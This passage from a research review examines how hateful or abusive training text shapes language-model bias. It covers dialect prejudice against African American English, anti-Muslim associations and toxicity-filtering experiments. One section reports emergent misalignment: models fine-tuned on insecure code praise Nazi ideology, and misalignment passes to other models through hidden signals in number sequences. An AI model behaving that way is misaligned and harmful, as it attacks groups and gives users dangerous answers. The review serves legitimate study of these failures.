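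Repeated posts affect training directly because each copy adds its own terms to the loss. In the example with 100 sentences, if users repost each hostile sentence once, 80 of the 140 sentences in the corpus are hostile, or 57 per cent. If harassment instead drives away the people who would have written half the neutral sentences, 40 of the remaining 70 are hostile, which is also 57 per cent. A developer can delete exact duplicates but has no comparable way to restore posts that people never wrote.

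Abusive posts can more easily change the portrayal of a group in a training corpus when few people write about that group. Trhlik and colleagues counted words related to various groups in a corpus of 100 million words. Words related to Christians made up 0.034 per cent of the corpus, compared with 0.008 per cent for Jews and 0.007 per cent for Muslims. That is only about 8,000 words related to Jews and 7,000 related to Muslims, so a few hundred abusive posts could noticeably change the portrayal of either group.

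The same corpus contained twice as many male words as female ones. To test whether this imbalance contributed to bias, the researchers copied every sentence containing a gendered word, swapped the gender in the copy, and added it to the corpus. A model trained on the balanced corpus was clearly less biased. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the balance rather than the extra text. These were small models that fill in hidden words, and the effect may differ in a large chatbot.

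Missing voices can also cause prejudice indirectly, by making some people's writing harder for a model to process. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) reports that models relied more on stereotypes when a text contained errors typical of second-language learners. In one example, a model correctly identified which of two workers a pronoun referred to, but chose the worker who fit the stereotype when the sentence contained errors.

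The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of a Llama model on exercises with such errors and another on the same exercises without them. They tested both on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. As they added errors to the questions, bias grew in the copy trained without errors but not in the copy trained with them. On a test of pronouns and occupations, bias grew in both copies, but less in the one trained with errors. This supports the explanation that the models defaulted to stereotypes when they failed to interpret the text correctly. A developer could therefore reduce one form of bias by including more writing from language learners in the training data, without removing any hateful posts.

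### When narrow training makes a model hostile more widely

Fine-tuning can make a model hostile even when the fine-tuning examples contain no hostility. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology, whereas the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

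Fine-tuning on insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for such code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues concluded that it matters whether the examples portray the assistant as having bad intentions. They also found emergent misalignment in a base model, so it does not depend on earlier post-training.

Most studies report a single rate of harmful answers, which may hide discrimination. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured discrimination and abusive content separately in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 narrow datasets. They expressed each change as a share of the possible increase:

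Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Averaged over the datasets, the change in discrimination ranged from 0.70 for Ministral-3-14B to practically zero for Qwen3.8-27B. For abusive content, the figures for these models were 0.64 and zero. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no harmful answers on the usual eight questions, but discrimination rose by an average of 0.18. If a model had previously discriminated in 10 per cent of its answers, a change of 0.18 would raise this to about 26 per cent.

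These figures are tentative, partly because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. Only the insecure code dataset lacked a closely matched harmless version for comparison. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for some of its wrong answers. Qwen's result may reflect its unusual design, since the fine-tuning method left much of the model unchanged.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that a model calculates internally as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. It responded most strongly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and they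 named it the "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave harmful answers. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. (Other researchers have found that toxicity itself corresponds to a direction in a model's activations.)

This suggests how training on bad code could lead a model to praise Nazis. If the pretraining text contains characters who give bad advice and insult people, a model may develop features that represent such characters. Strengthening these features lowers the loss on examples of bad advice but also makes insults more likely. Wang and colleagues identified what the toxic persona feature responds to by running pages from WebText through the model. That does not show that GPT-4o learned the feature from those pages.

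A later experiment supports their explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a group of persona-related directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that fine-tuning switches a model to an evil persona. The study used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 chat prompts were from the fine-tuning examples. The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Converting the examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, roughly halved the misalignment on average. *What Shapes Emergent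 Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how a model would do on individual questions afterwards.

Li and colleagues also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Removing that direction from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made the second model more misaligned. This result is hard to reconcile with a single direction causing all emergent misalignment, though persona features could still contribute in some cases. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause an open question.

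This disagreement affects what harm to expect when a company fine-tunes a model on posts that abuse one minority. If the posts strengthen a general toxic persona, the model may also produce hostile output about other minorities and give harmful advice. If the effect depends on similarity to the training examples, most of the harm should appear in answers to prompts that resemble the posts.

Most of these experiments used examples written by other models. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written data, they found broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. When they mixed good and bad examples, harmful answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad, although the toxic persona feature became more active at 5 per cent. Hateful text makes up a much smaller share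 of most corpora. But pretraining is far longer than fine-tuning and covers many more subjects, so these thresholds may not apply to it.

### Bias in text that never names the group

Cho, Kim and colleagues reported in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026) that a model can pick up bias against a group from text that does not mention the group. They had a deliberately biased model write stories and code, removed everything that referred to the group, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. They then tested these models on BBQ questions that give too little information to answer, so the only correct reply is "unknown".

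Training on the stories raised bias scores by an average of 25 points for a Llama model, 20 for Mistral and 16 for OLMo. The largest increase, 46 points, was in Llama's bias against Muslims. These figures use the highest score reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the effect. The models also gave more biased answers to open questions. One described African Americans as tending to excel in sports and music, and Asian Americans in academic work and science.

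The effect was generally stronger when both models came from the same family, and OLMo's average bias fell slightly after training on text from a model from another family. Training on text from an ordinary model reduced bias, and mathematical text had no meaningful effect. The tests covered only models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

Cho and colleagues also tried to transmit the opposite of several stereotypes, such as the idea that Black people are academic, and the effect was about ten times weaker. They suggest that fine-tuning more easily strengthens associations a model already learned in pretraining. If so, prejudice in the pretraining data could make a model more vulnerable to this kind of fine-tuning later.

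In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had found a similar effect with text that contained only numbers. They misaligned a copy of GPT-4.1 by training it on insecure code, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A second copy, fine-tuned on these sequences, gave harmful answers about 10 per cent of the time, at least ten times as often as the comparison copies.

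Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the two models started from the same or closely matched base models. They also proved that if two networks start with the same weights and one takes a small training step, training the other to imitate its output generally moves the other's weights in a similar direction, whatever the output is about. Nature Asia notes that the traits in the study, such as a favourite animal, were mostly simple and that the mechanism is still unclear.

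This theorem cannot explain how bias passes from human posts to a language model, because people do not share starting weights with the model. It might apply to posts written by a chatbot that does share them. A developer who trains on recent social media text will probably collect some chatbot posts, but neither study tested a mixture of chatbot and human posts.

### Where the mirror fails

The claim that a model mirrors its data fits best when a base model continues text similar to its corpus by random sampling. GPT-3 is more than a thousand times larger than the GPT-2 model that Gehman and colleagues tested, yet the two were almost equally likely to produce toxic continuations of non-toxic prompts. They were also similarly toxic without a prompt, which Gehman and colleagues suggest is because OpenAI had designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's.

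Counting slurs in a corpus is a poor way to predict even a base model's output. The Microsoft audit found that pages discussing hate outnumber pages promoting it. Many of the pages discussing hate quote a slur to condemn it, and a model trained on them learns that condemnation often follows the slur. Slur counts also give little direct evidence of how a model will make decisions. A corpus may contain many insults about a group but no examples of someone ranking job applicants from that group, so a separate test is needed to find out whether the prejudice affects such rankings.

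Post-training weakens the link further. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy scores across models pretrained on different text. After post-training, most of the differences had disappeared. Some models still scored higher for psychopathy, but the results were inconclusive. The tests measured personality traits, not prejudice, so they are only indirect evidence about discrimination.

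Even without post-training, output need not change in proportion to the corpus. In the example with 100 sentences, suppose a developer removes 29 of the 40 hostile ones. The hostile word now ends 11 sentences and each neutral word ends ten. A model that matches these frequencies and always chooses the most likely word will still give the hostile word every time. If the developer removes two more hostile sentences, such a model will never give the hostile word.

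## Which groups are harmed, and how?

The evidence is strongest for Black Americans. Well-known models from 2024 and 2025 still tend to rate texts in African American English as less professional and their writers as less employable. For other groups, the evidence is older, weaker or mixed. Researchers have mostly studied models' answers to test prompts, which are weak evidence of what happens to real applicants or users. Researchers who name a cause usually point to the pretraining text in general, and they tend not to test this assumption.

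### Speakers of African American English

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, the "be" in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" shows that the feeling is habitual. Speakers of the dialect earn less than other Americans and face discrimination from landlords and courts.

Sociolinguists study such attitudes with the matched-guise method, in which they play recordings in different dialects or languages and ask listeners what the speakers are like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They inserted a tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured the probability of next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They then repeated this with the tweet translated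 into Standard American English. The prompts did not mention race.

A word's association with African American English is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

score(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | tweet i in African American English) / P(x | tweet i in Standard American English)]

If "lazy" is twice as likely after the African American English version of every tweet, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average.

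The researchers used 2,019 tweets with translations. They also used 2,000 unpaired tweets in the two dialects, because people who write in different dialects often write about different subjects. The unpaired comparison is less controlled, but it is closer to what a program would encounter if it screened job applicants' posts. The two sets gave consistent results, so the main figures combine them. The tweets served only as test material, so the experiment does not show that the models learned their prejudice from Twitter.

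Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, starting in 1933, in which American students chose the words they thought best described various ethnic groups. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" especially strongly with African American English. All three were among the five words that students chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951.

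The models produced much more favourable adjectives when the prompts named African Americans than when they contained only the dialect. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the top adjectives were all positive when the group was named and all negative when only the dialect was present. This is covert bias, a prejudice that appears in a model's judgements about people but not in its answers to direct questions about the group.

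Further tests with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors indicated that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" ("about to"), were enough to evoke the stereotypes.

Hofmann and colleagues concluded that the models' covert stereotypes about African Americans were more negative than any that experimenters had recorded in people. This comparison is uneven because the students in those experiments knew which ethnic group they were describing, and some may have hidden their views. Asking people to judge the tweets the models judged would be a fairer test.

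### Jobs and criminal verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues next measured how strongly the models associated occupations with each dialect. The average score was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4.5 per cent less likely after a tweet in African American English. The occupations least associated with the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier, guard and several in music and entertainment. The association scores explained about 19 per cent of the variation in the occupations' prestige.

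In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases where the text was in African American English, compared with 22.8 per cent where it was in Standard American English. The base version of T5 did not follow this pattern for death sentences, and the researchers could not test T5 on convictions.

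A company or court that used a model in this way would cause allocative harm. The experiments show that dialect can change a model's decision when the model has almost no other information about the person. No court would convict someone on the basis of a tweet, and the effect might be smaller if the model also had a CV or a case file.

### Preference training and covert bias

To see whether post-training helps, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They rated the top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive):

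| Average rating of the top adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When the prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When the prompt only contains the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Overt associations became significantly more positive after training with human feedback, but the change in covert associations was not statistically significant. Human feedback therefore seems to have widened the gap between overt and covert bias. Larger models also showed less overt and more covert prejudice, although they were better at processing African American English.

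GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in other ways. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by training their own models. They applied three kinds of preference training to the base model Llama 3 8B and one of the three to a Mistral model. The overt associations changed somewhat, but the overall pattern of covert associations barely changed, even when they translated the training examples into African American English.

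Llama associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English, a different pattern from the one Hofmann and colleagues had reported. The results for jobs were closer to the earlier ones. With unpaired tweets, nearly every model that Barnhart and colleagues tested associated less prestigious jobs with African American English.

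Preference training may add to the problem. Many developers use a reward model, which learns from people's choices between competing answers and then scores the answers of the model being trained. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4 per cent less often on average when the texts were in African American English, and often scored these texts lower than equivalent ones in mainstream English.

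### Where the dialect prejudice comes from

Hofmann and colleagues think the models learned the prejudice from web text. They cite "mock ebonics", parody of the dialect meant to ridicule its speakers, as an extreme example. They argue that developers filter out or train away much of the open racism but take no comparable steps against covert racism. The web-text explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the pretraining text.

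Barnhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B showed the covert pattern before any preference training, so the pattern must have come from pretraining. But the pretraining text contains far more than social media. A model could also learn to associate the dialect with low-status jobs without reading any abuse, for instance if professors and economists seldom use it in their published writing.

### An objection to the tweets

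Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, argue that the paired tweets are unsuitable for this kind of test. The crowd workers who translated them were told to correct the punctuation, write out abbreviations and remove emoticons, so the translations are more formal as well as in another dialect. The workers also removed swear words, although they were told to keep most of them. In more than 10 per cent of the pairs that Harvey and colleagues searched, the original contained more swear words than the translation. A model might therefore judge the original more harshly because of the swearing.

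Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the tweets with others originally written in a more standard dialect. Hofmann and colleagues had already done this with their unpaired tweets, and the results were consistent. But the unpaired tweets also differ in subject matter, so neither set isolates dialect perfectly. The tests of individual grammatical features are better evidence that dialect itself plays a part.

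### Do newer models show the same prejudice?

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3-mini. Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages in both dialects, keeping the content the same, instead of using tweets. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text.

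| Judgement | Average change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 points | 18 of 19 |

The largest gaps are the hardest to interpret. Some features of the dialect, such as "ain't", are also common in informal English, so a model may rate the tone as unprofessional partly because the text seems casual. Casualness does not explain as easily why the models rated the writers as less intelligent. Since all 19 models rated the same small set of texts, any flaw in the texts would affect all the results.

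Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) reused the 2,019 paired tweets in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. To compare the traits, they divided the average difference in rating between the two versions by the standard deviation of the differences. This gives a measure called Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

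When the models rated the tweets separately, they rated the standard versions as more articulate, with an effect of about 0.6 to 0.7, but rated both versions almost equally for determination. The gaps generally grew when the models rated both versions side by side, as they might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect rose by 52 per cent. Side-by-side rating had a weaker effect in other versions of Llama.

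Kondapally and colleagues also labelled the dialects in some prompts. When tweets were shown side by side, the labels increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, a result they describe as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings. However, Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues both named and showed the dialect. A model could speak well of African Americans in general and still judge a text less favourably when it is labelled as African American English.

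The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. The training reduced the gaps for some traits but increased them for others, and it was particularly unreliable when the model rated tweets side by side. The objection about formality and swearing applies to this study as well as to the one by Hofmann and colleagues.

One small test found less bias in job decisions. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little difference between the dialects in the jobs they chose. The study used only 15 pairs of sentences, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also gave the models just two jobs to choose from, whereas Hofmann and colleagues compared dozens.

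### Black, Asian and Hispanic names

Törnberg also inserted names associated with different groups into 211 short biographies and compared the models' answers. The hiring results were the reverse of the dialect results. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. In studies of human employers, applicants with minority names usually get fewer replies.

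Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for a form of bias that outsiders can easily check. Swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha" on an application and comparing the results is simple, but few people think of changing the dialect. The experiment did not examine the models' training, so this explanation is untested. Still, an employer who checked a model only by swapping names could miss a large penalty for African American English.

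The names also evoked stereotypes, though the effects were much smaller than for dialect. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, by an average of 1.2 points, but the difference was statistically significant in only one model. The models tended to rate people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident and less suited to leadership. They more often judged people with Hispanic names to be poor. For all four minority groups in the study, nearly every model gave lower ratings for self-discipline.

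Of 2,964 comparisons, only 116 were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, so the evidence rests mainly on how consistently the models erred in the same direction. That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on similar text are not independent.

### Muslims and people with Arab names

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted 66 completions as violent, compared with about 15 per cent when the phrase was about Christians. They also had GPT-3 complete analogies of the form "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to…", and it produced "terrorist" or a related word 23 per cent of the time. No other religious group had such a strong link to a single stereotypical noun.

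The count of 66 is probably too high. Abid and colleagues classified a completion as violent if it contained a keyword such as "shot" or "ax", even as part of another word. This rule would count one completion they printed, in which two Muslims order "two shots of vodka", as violent. But they applied the same rule to every religion, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Muslims and Christians.

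Later tests suggest that post-training reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports two replications with a newer version of GPT-3, each using 300 completions. About 3 per cent of the completions about Muslims were violent, and none of those about Christians or Hindus were. In 27 per cent of the violent completions, the characters named in the prompt did not commit the violence. If the same was true of the original experiment, a simple count of its violent completions exaggerates how often GPT-3 portrayed Muslims as attackers.

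*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found that a GPT model's low rate of violent completions depended on the wording of the prompt. The rate rose several-fold when the names of religions were replaced with personal names common among their followers. ChatGPT, which came out later, showed a much stronger bias than the earlier model with either kind of prompt. An improvement in one version of a model may therefore not carry over to the next.

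Those models are now several generations old. Törnberg's more recent study included Arab names, which are only a rough substitute for religion because many Arabs are not Muslims and most Muslims are not Arabs. Sixteen of the 19 models rated people with Arab names as less warm, and 17 rated them as worse communicators, by an average of 2.4 points in each case. But every model rated them as more hireable, by 7.6 points on average. Developers may have corrected the models' hiring judgements without changing their other associations.

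*Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims* (2025), a review, points out that the rate of violent completions covers only one stereotype. A model could stop writing about bombs and still consistently describe Muslims as backward or untrustworthy.

Abid and colleagues state that GPT-3 learned to associate Muslims with violence during pretraining, but they did not test which training text the association came from. It could have come from hostile posts or from news reports, since newspapers have covered attacks by Muslim extremists at length. A model trained only on newspapers might have learned a similar association.

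### Jews

Abid and colleagues found that GPT-3 completed the analogy about "Jewish" with "money" in 5 per cent of cases. They made 100 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. The result shows that GPT-3 had learned an old antisemitic stereotype, but it is little evidence of how often later models repeat it. The 2022 replications compared Muslims only with Christians and Hindus, and Törnberg did not test Jewish names.

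The more recent *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) tests whether models recognise antisemitism in other people's posts. The smallest Llama model refused to answer more often than any other model, and Google's Gemma models gave the most ambiguous answers. Instructions that guided the models through the decision step by step almost eliminated Llama's refusals. The study recommends telling a model to check for sarcasm and to consider whether a post promotes antisemitism or raises awareness of it.

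If a platform uses a model that refuses to classify antisemitic posts, Jewish users get worse service because they are less protected. But a model that is poor at detecting antisemitism won't necessarily write antisemitic text itself. Grok, a widely used chatbot, did post antisemitic text in July 2025, though a single episode doesn't show how common this is across models.

### Queer and transgender people

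Models can also harm people by treating their ordinary speech as abuse. Some queer people use former slurs as positive names for themselves. Dorn, Kezar and Lerman collected non-derogatory uses of such words, had gender-queer people label them, and tested whether five language models could recognise them as harmless. Cohen (2024) reports in *Flagged for Being Queer* that in some cases the models were right less than 24 per cent of the time. The models did worst when the writers were queer themselves.

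A platform that relied on such a model might remove these posts. Its queer users would then get worse service than others, and the group would become less visible. If a developer later trained a model on the remaining posts, it would have fewer examples of queer people speaking for themselves.

In a related study of Twitter, members of the same team found that non-binary users received fewer likes, retweets and followers than men and women. Toxicity classifiers also rated their tweets as more toxic. The study measured outcomes for real users, but its findings do not prove that the classifiers reduced anyone's audience. The non-binary users were also less active, which could account for some of the difference.

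Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, cites an earlier study in which 13 per cent of models' sentence completions about LGBTQIA+ people contained attacks on their identity. Her own experiment suggests that some of this hostility may be tied to the topic of sexuality in general. She tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT preferred insulting sentences to friendly ones about various groups. BERT and RoBERTa preferred the insults more often when the sentences used words for the majority sexual orientation than when they used words for minority ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result does not support the idea that these models single out queer people for insults.

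### Women and disabled people

Elsafoury's experiment also covered gender and disability. It combined 78 words for groups with 21 pairs of adjectives to make pairs of sentences such as "You are a dumb …" and "You are a friendly …". As in CrowS-Pairs, the score is the percentage of pairs in which a model rated the insulting sentence as more likely, and 50 means no tendency either way.

| Words for | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
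|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 68.2 | 66.6 | 53.9 |
| Marginalised gender groups, including women | 47.6 | 44.8 | 51.7 |
| Marginalised ethnic groups | 58.0 | 54.2 | 51.9 |

All three models were biased towards insults about disabled people, and in BERT and ALBERT this bias was stronger than for ethnic minorities. There is no comparison with non-disabled people, because few texts use a specific word for them. The models showed little or no bias towards insults about women, but they may still have been biased against women, because sexism often takes other forms. In another study that Elsafoury cites, 9 per cent of model-generated text about women referred to sexual promiscuity.

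Some sentences were ungrammatical, such as "You are a incredible …". Since this method scores shared words such as "a", these errors may have moved the results away from 50 for reasons unrelated to prejudice. They should affect comparisons between groups less, because every group had the same adjectives.

Elsafoury came closer than most researchers to linking this kind of bias with online abuse. She compared the models' bias scores with surveys from Finland, Germany, the UK and the US on how many women, members of ethnic minorities and LGBTQ people had experienced online hate. Groups that experienced more hate generally had higher scores, and the correlations were strongest for BERT.

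But each correlation is based on only three groups. With three points, even a correlation of 0.99 would not be statistically significant at the usual level. BERT is also a poor example of learning from social media, because its developers trained it on Wikipedia and books. Widespread prejudice could lead to both online abuse and biased descriptions in books, without one causing the other. These are also small, older models, so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

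### Real decisions and everyday service

Hofmann and colleagues warn that dialect prejudice may already affect hiring where companies use language models to screen applicants, for example by processing their social media posts. They did not document such a case, and neither Törnberg nor Kondapally and colleagues followed real applicants. Their experiments show a risk of allocative harm but not how many people have been denied a job because of it.

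Dialect has affected people's decisions in documented cases. Harvey and colleagues describe one in which the Louisiana Supreme Court treated a suspect's request for a "lawyer, dawg" as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog". To find out whether a model adds to such discrimination, researchers would need to compare how the model and the people it replaces decide the same cases.

A test of Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, provides more direct evidence of worse service. Harvey and colleagues asked it questions in Standard American English and five other dialects. They used a program to rewrite questions that Amazon had suggested or published, and also made versions with typing errors. They submitted 720 different prompts by hand.

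Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in Standard American English. It was also more likely to ask for clarification or say that it lacked information when questions were in Indian or Singaporean English. Many of the errors occurred because the question left out "is", as is common in African American and Singaporean English. Rufus answered questions such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" incorrectly 6 per cent of the time, but 69 per cent of the time without the "is", because it often searched for other products instead of answering.

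Rufus's worse answers look more like a failure to interpret the question than hostility towards the speaker. Training on more text in these dialects might correct the problem, but removing abusive posts probably would not. Millions of people can use Rufus, but the audit's questions came from researchers and a program, so the audit does not show how often real customers received worse answers.

In an earlier study that Harvey and colleagues describe, native speakers judged how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 responded to prompts in dialects that included Indian, Nigerian, Kenyan and Jamaican English. Responses to the less prestigious dialects were more stereotyped, demeaning and condescending. Such responses cause representational harm, in addition to the harm from poorer service seen with Rufus.

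Sometimes a dialect seems to make models refuse less often. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. In some prompts the user claimed to be Black, white or Singaporean, and in others the instructions were in African American or Singaporean English. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never when the instructions were in dialect. With dialect, the completions were slightly closer to the original text but more negative, especially about politics and religion.

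Haq and Saldías suggest that the models' safety training responds to explicit words for a group but not to a dialect. A Black user could therefore receive either less help or less protection from offensive text, depending on whether the prompt states the user's identity or only signals it through dialect. This result is compatible with the Rufus audit, in which the question itself was in dialect. Haq and Saldías changed only the instruction and left the sentence to be completed in standard English, so the models had little dialect to process.

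## What happens when a model is trained on more or less abusive text?

Training a model on more abusive text usually makes it write more abuse, and removing abusive text from the training data usually makes it write less. The experiments largely agree on this for toxic language in general, but it is less clear whether a model also becomes more prejudiced against particular groups, because few experiments measured that separately. Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2023. These early results come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and may not carry over to current chatbots, which are much larger and go through extensive post-training.

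### Further training on toxic or harmless pages

The easiest way to test the effect of abusive text is to train a finished model further. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues did this with the smallest version of GPT-2 (roughly 117 million parameters). They continued its pretraining on about 150,000 documents from OpenWebText, using toxic documents for one copy and non-toxic documents for another. Each copy then generated 25 short texts at a time, with or without a prompt. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 reached a toxicity score of 0.5.

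| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Trained further on non-toxic pages | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Trained further on toxic pages | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Without a prompt, all 25 texts start from the same point, so the chance that any single text is toxic can be calculated directly from these figures. It was 1.6 per cent for the original GPT-2. Training a copy on toxic pages raised the chance to 10 per cent, about six times as high, and training a copy on non-toxic pages lowered it to 0.4 per cent, about a quarter of the original.

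These are large changes for so little training, since WebText has more than 50 times as many documents as the researchers used. The order of training probably matters, because text used last is likely to have more influence than the same text scattered through a large corpus. The experiment shows that toxic text can cause toxic output, but it can't show how toxic GPT-2 would have been if OpenAI had left toxic pages out from the start.

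Further training on harmless pages did not erase what GPT-2 had learned earlier. Given toxic prompts, the retrained copy still produced at least one toxic continuation 59 per cent of the time. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised some toxic text, or that toxic examples affect it more strongly and are harder to unlearn. Harmless prompts also made the copy trained on toxic pages less likely to write something toxic than it was with no prompt.

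The researchers also trained a copy of GPT-2 on documents that each began with a label, toxic or non-toxic, and asked it for text with the non-toxic label. Without any other prompt, the chance of a toxic text was 0.26, so labelling helped much less than leaving the toxic documents out. Banning the original GPT-2 from using a list of slurs and swearwords reduced the chance only to 0.27, so most of the toxicity that Perspective detected did not depend on those words.

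None of these figures measures discrimination, since a toxicity score does not show whether a text attacks a group.

### Filtering a corpus before pretraining

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of training order by pretraining models from scratch. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, filtering or sources of the text. The text came from C4, which is drawn from Common Crawl, and the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 sources. They used a version of C4 that included the pages its makers had originally removed with a list of "bad words".

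For the main toxicity experiment, they removed every document with a Perspective score above a threshold, and lowered the threshold from one model to the next. They also trained one model on a corpus without its *least* toxic documents, and another on a corpus without any document containing a word from the "bad words" list.

They tested the models' output in two ways. One test used the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations of each. The other used prompts about gender, race and religion, with 50 continuations of each, and measured what percentage of the continuations were toxic. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text written by others. The score for this is the chance that a model rates a random toxic text above a random harmless one. The results for C4 were:

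| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Toxic continuations of prompts about groups | Change in ability to recognise toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (score below 0.06) | 92.2% | 49.6% | 4.8% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 3.9% | – |
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7% | 41.9% | 3.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | 3.1% | −0.9% |
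| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | 2.4% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | 1.8% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | 1.2% | −5.2% |
| Containing a listed word | 78.6% | 31.8% | 2.3% | −1.8% |

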